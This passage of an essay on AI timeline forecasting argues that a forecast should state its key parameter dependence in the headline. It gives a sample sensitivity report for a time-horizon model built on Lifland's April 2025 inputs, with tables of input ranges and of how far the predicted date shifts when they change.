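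AI 2027 fell short on that last condition. Lifland acknowledged that the team had not stated prominently in the timelines write-up how much it relied on debatable parameter choices, an omission that had frustrated him in other people's forecasts. He thought they had conveyed the point indirectly by showing three sets of forecasts at the top, one with a median of 2032. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because readers might then dismiss the model as useless, and he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning.

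The case for publishing a forecast is strong if readers can see its weaknesses as easily as its date. A common reporting format would help, because forecasters would no longer have to decide how much doubt to report. However, people shared AI 2027's graph without the appendix, and they would do the same with a forecast that had a perfect sensitivity report. The forecast's most important dependence therefore belongs in the headline or caption, for example "2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2032 with FutureSearch's."

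### A sample report

Here is a completed report for the simple horizon model. It uses Lifland's inputs from April 2025, so it is an illustration, not a current forecast.

**Forecast.** The 80% time horizon reaches the level that Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need after 73 months, in April 2031.

**Model.** Waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon), counted from March 2025 whenever someone runs it.

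| Input | Central value | 80% range | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present horizon | 15 minutes | None stated | METR | Measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | Lifland and Jurkovic | Judgement, based on trends of 3.5 and 7 months |
| Required horizon | 10 working years | 1 month to 1,200 years | Lifland | Judgement, with no direct measurement |
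| Growth curve | Every doubling takes equally long | Not applicable | Lifland and Jurkovic | Structural choice, to which Lifland gave 45% |

**Single and joint changes.** Every input not named in a row stays at its central value.

| Input changed | Early setting | Wait (months) | Late setting | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present horizon | 30 minutes | 69 | 7.5 minutes | 78 |
| Doubling time | 2.5 months | 41 | 9 months | 147 |
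| Required horizon | 1 month | 42 | 1,200 years | 104 |
| Growth curve | Each doubling 10% shorter | 37 | Each doubling 10% longer | 168 |
| Doubling time and required horizon | 2.5 months, 1 month | 23 | 9 months, 1,200 years | 209 |
| Doubling time and growth curve | 2.5 months, 10% shorter | 21 | 9 months, 10% longer | 335 |

If the doubling time and the required horizon have independent lognormal distributions, the median wait is about 74 months and the 80% interval runs from about 32 to 158 months. The doubling time alone accounts for 67% of the variance, the required horizon alone for 26%, and their interaction for 7%. This calculation holds the growth curve and the present horizon fixed, so the interval is too narrow.

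**What would reverse the conclusion.** Suppose the conclusion is that the horizon will not reach the required level by December 2027, 33 months after the start. Any one of these changes would reverse it:

- a doubling time of 2.0 months, which is below the stated range
- a required horizon of 40 hours, also below the stated range
- a present horizon of 124 hours instead of 15 minutes
- a growth curve on which each doubling takes 12% less time than the last

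A smaller pair of changes has the same effect. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first doubling only has to take 4.0 months instead of 4.5. Lifland considered both values plausible, so the conclusion is not robust.

**Other items.**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adjustment to the output | None. Lifland's own all-things-considered median was 2030. |
| Left out | Research speedups from AI, the time needed to make the system cheap and fast, and companies' unreleased systems |
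| Code | The equation above, which runs in any spreadsheet |
| Version | 1.0, with inputs from April 2025 |
| Known problem | A lognormal distribution over 2.5 to 9 months has a median of 4.7 months, not 4.5. Using 4.7 as the central value moves the forecast to August 2031. |
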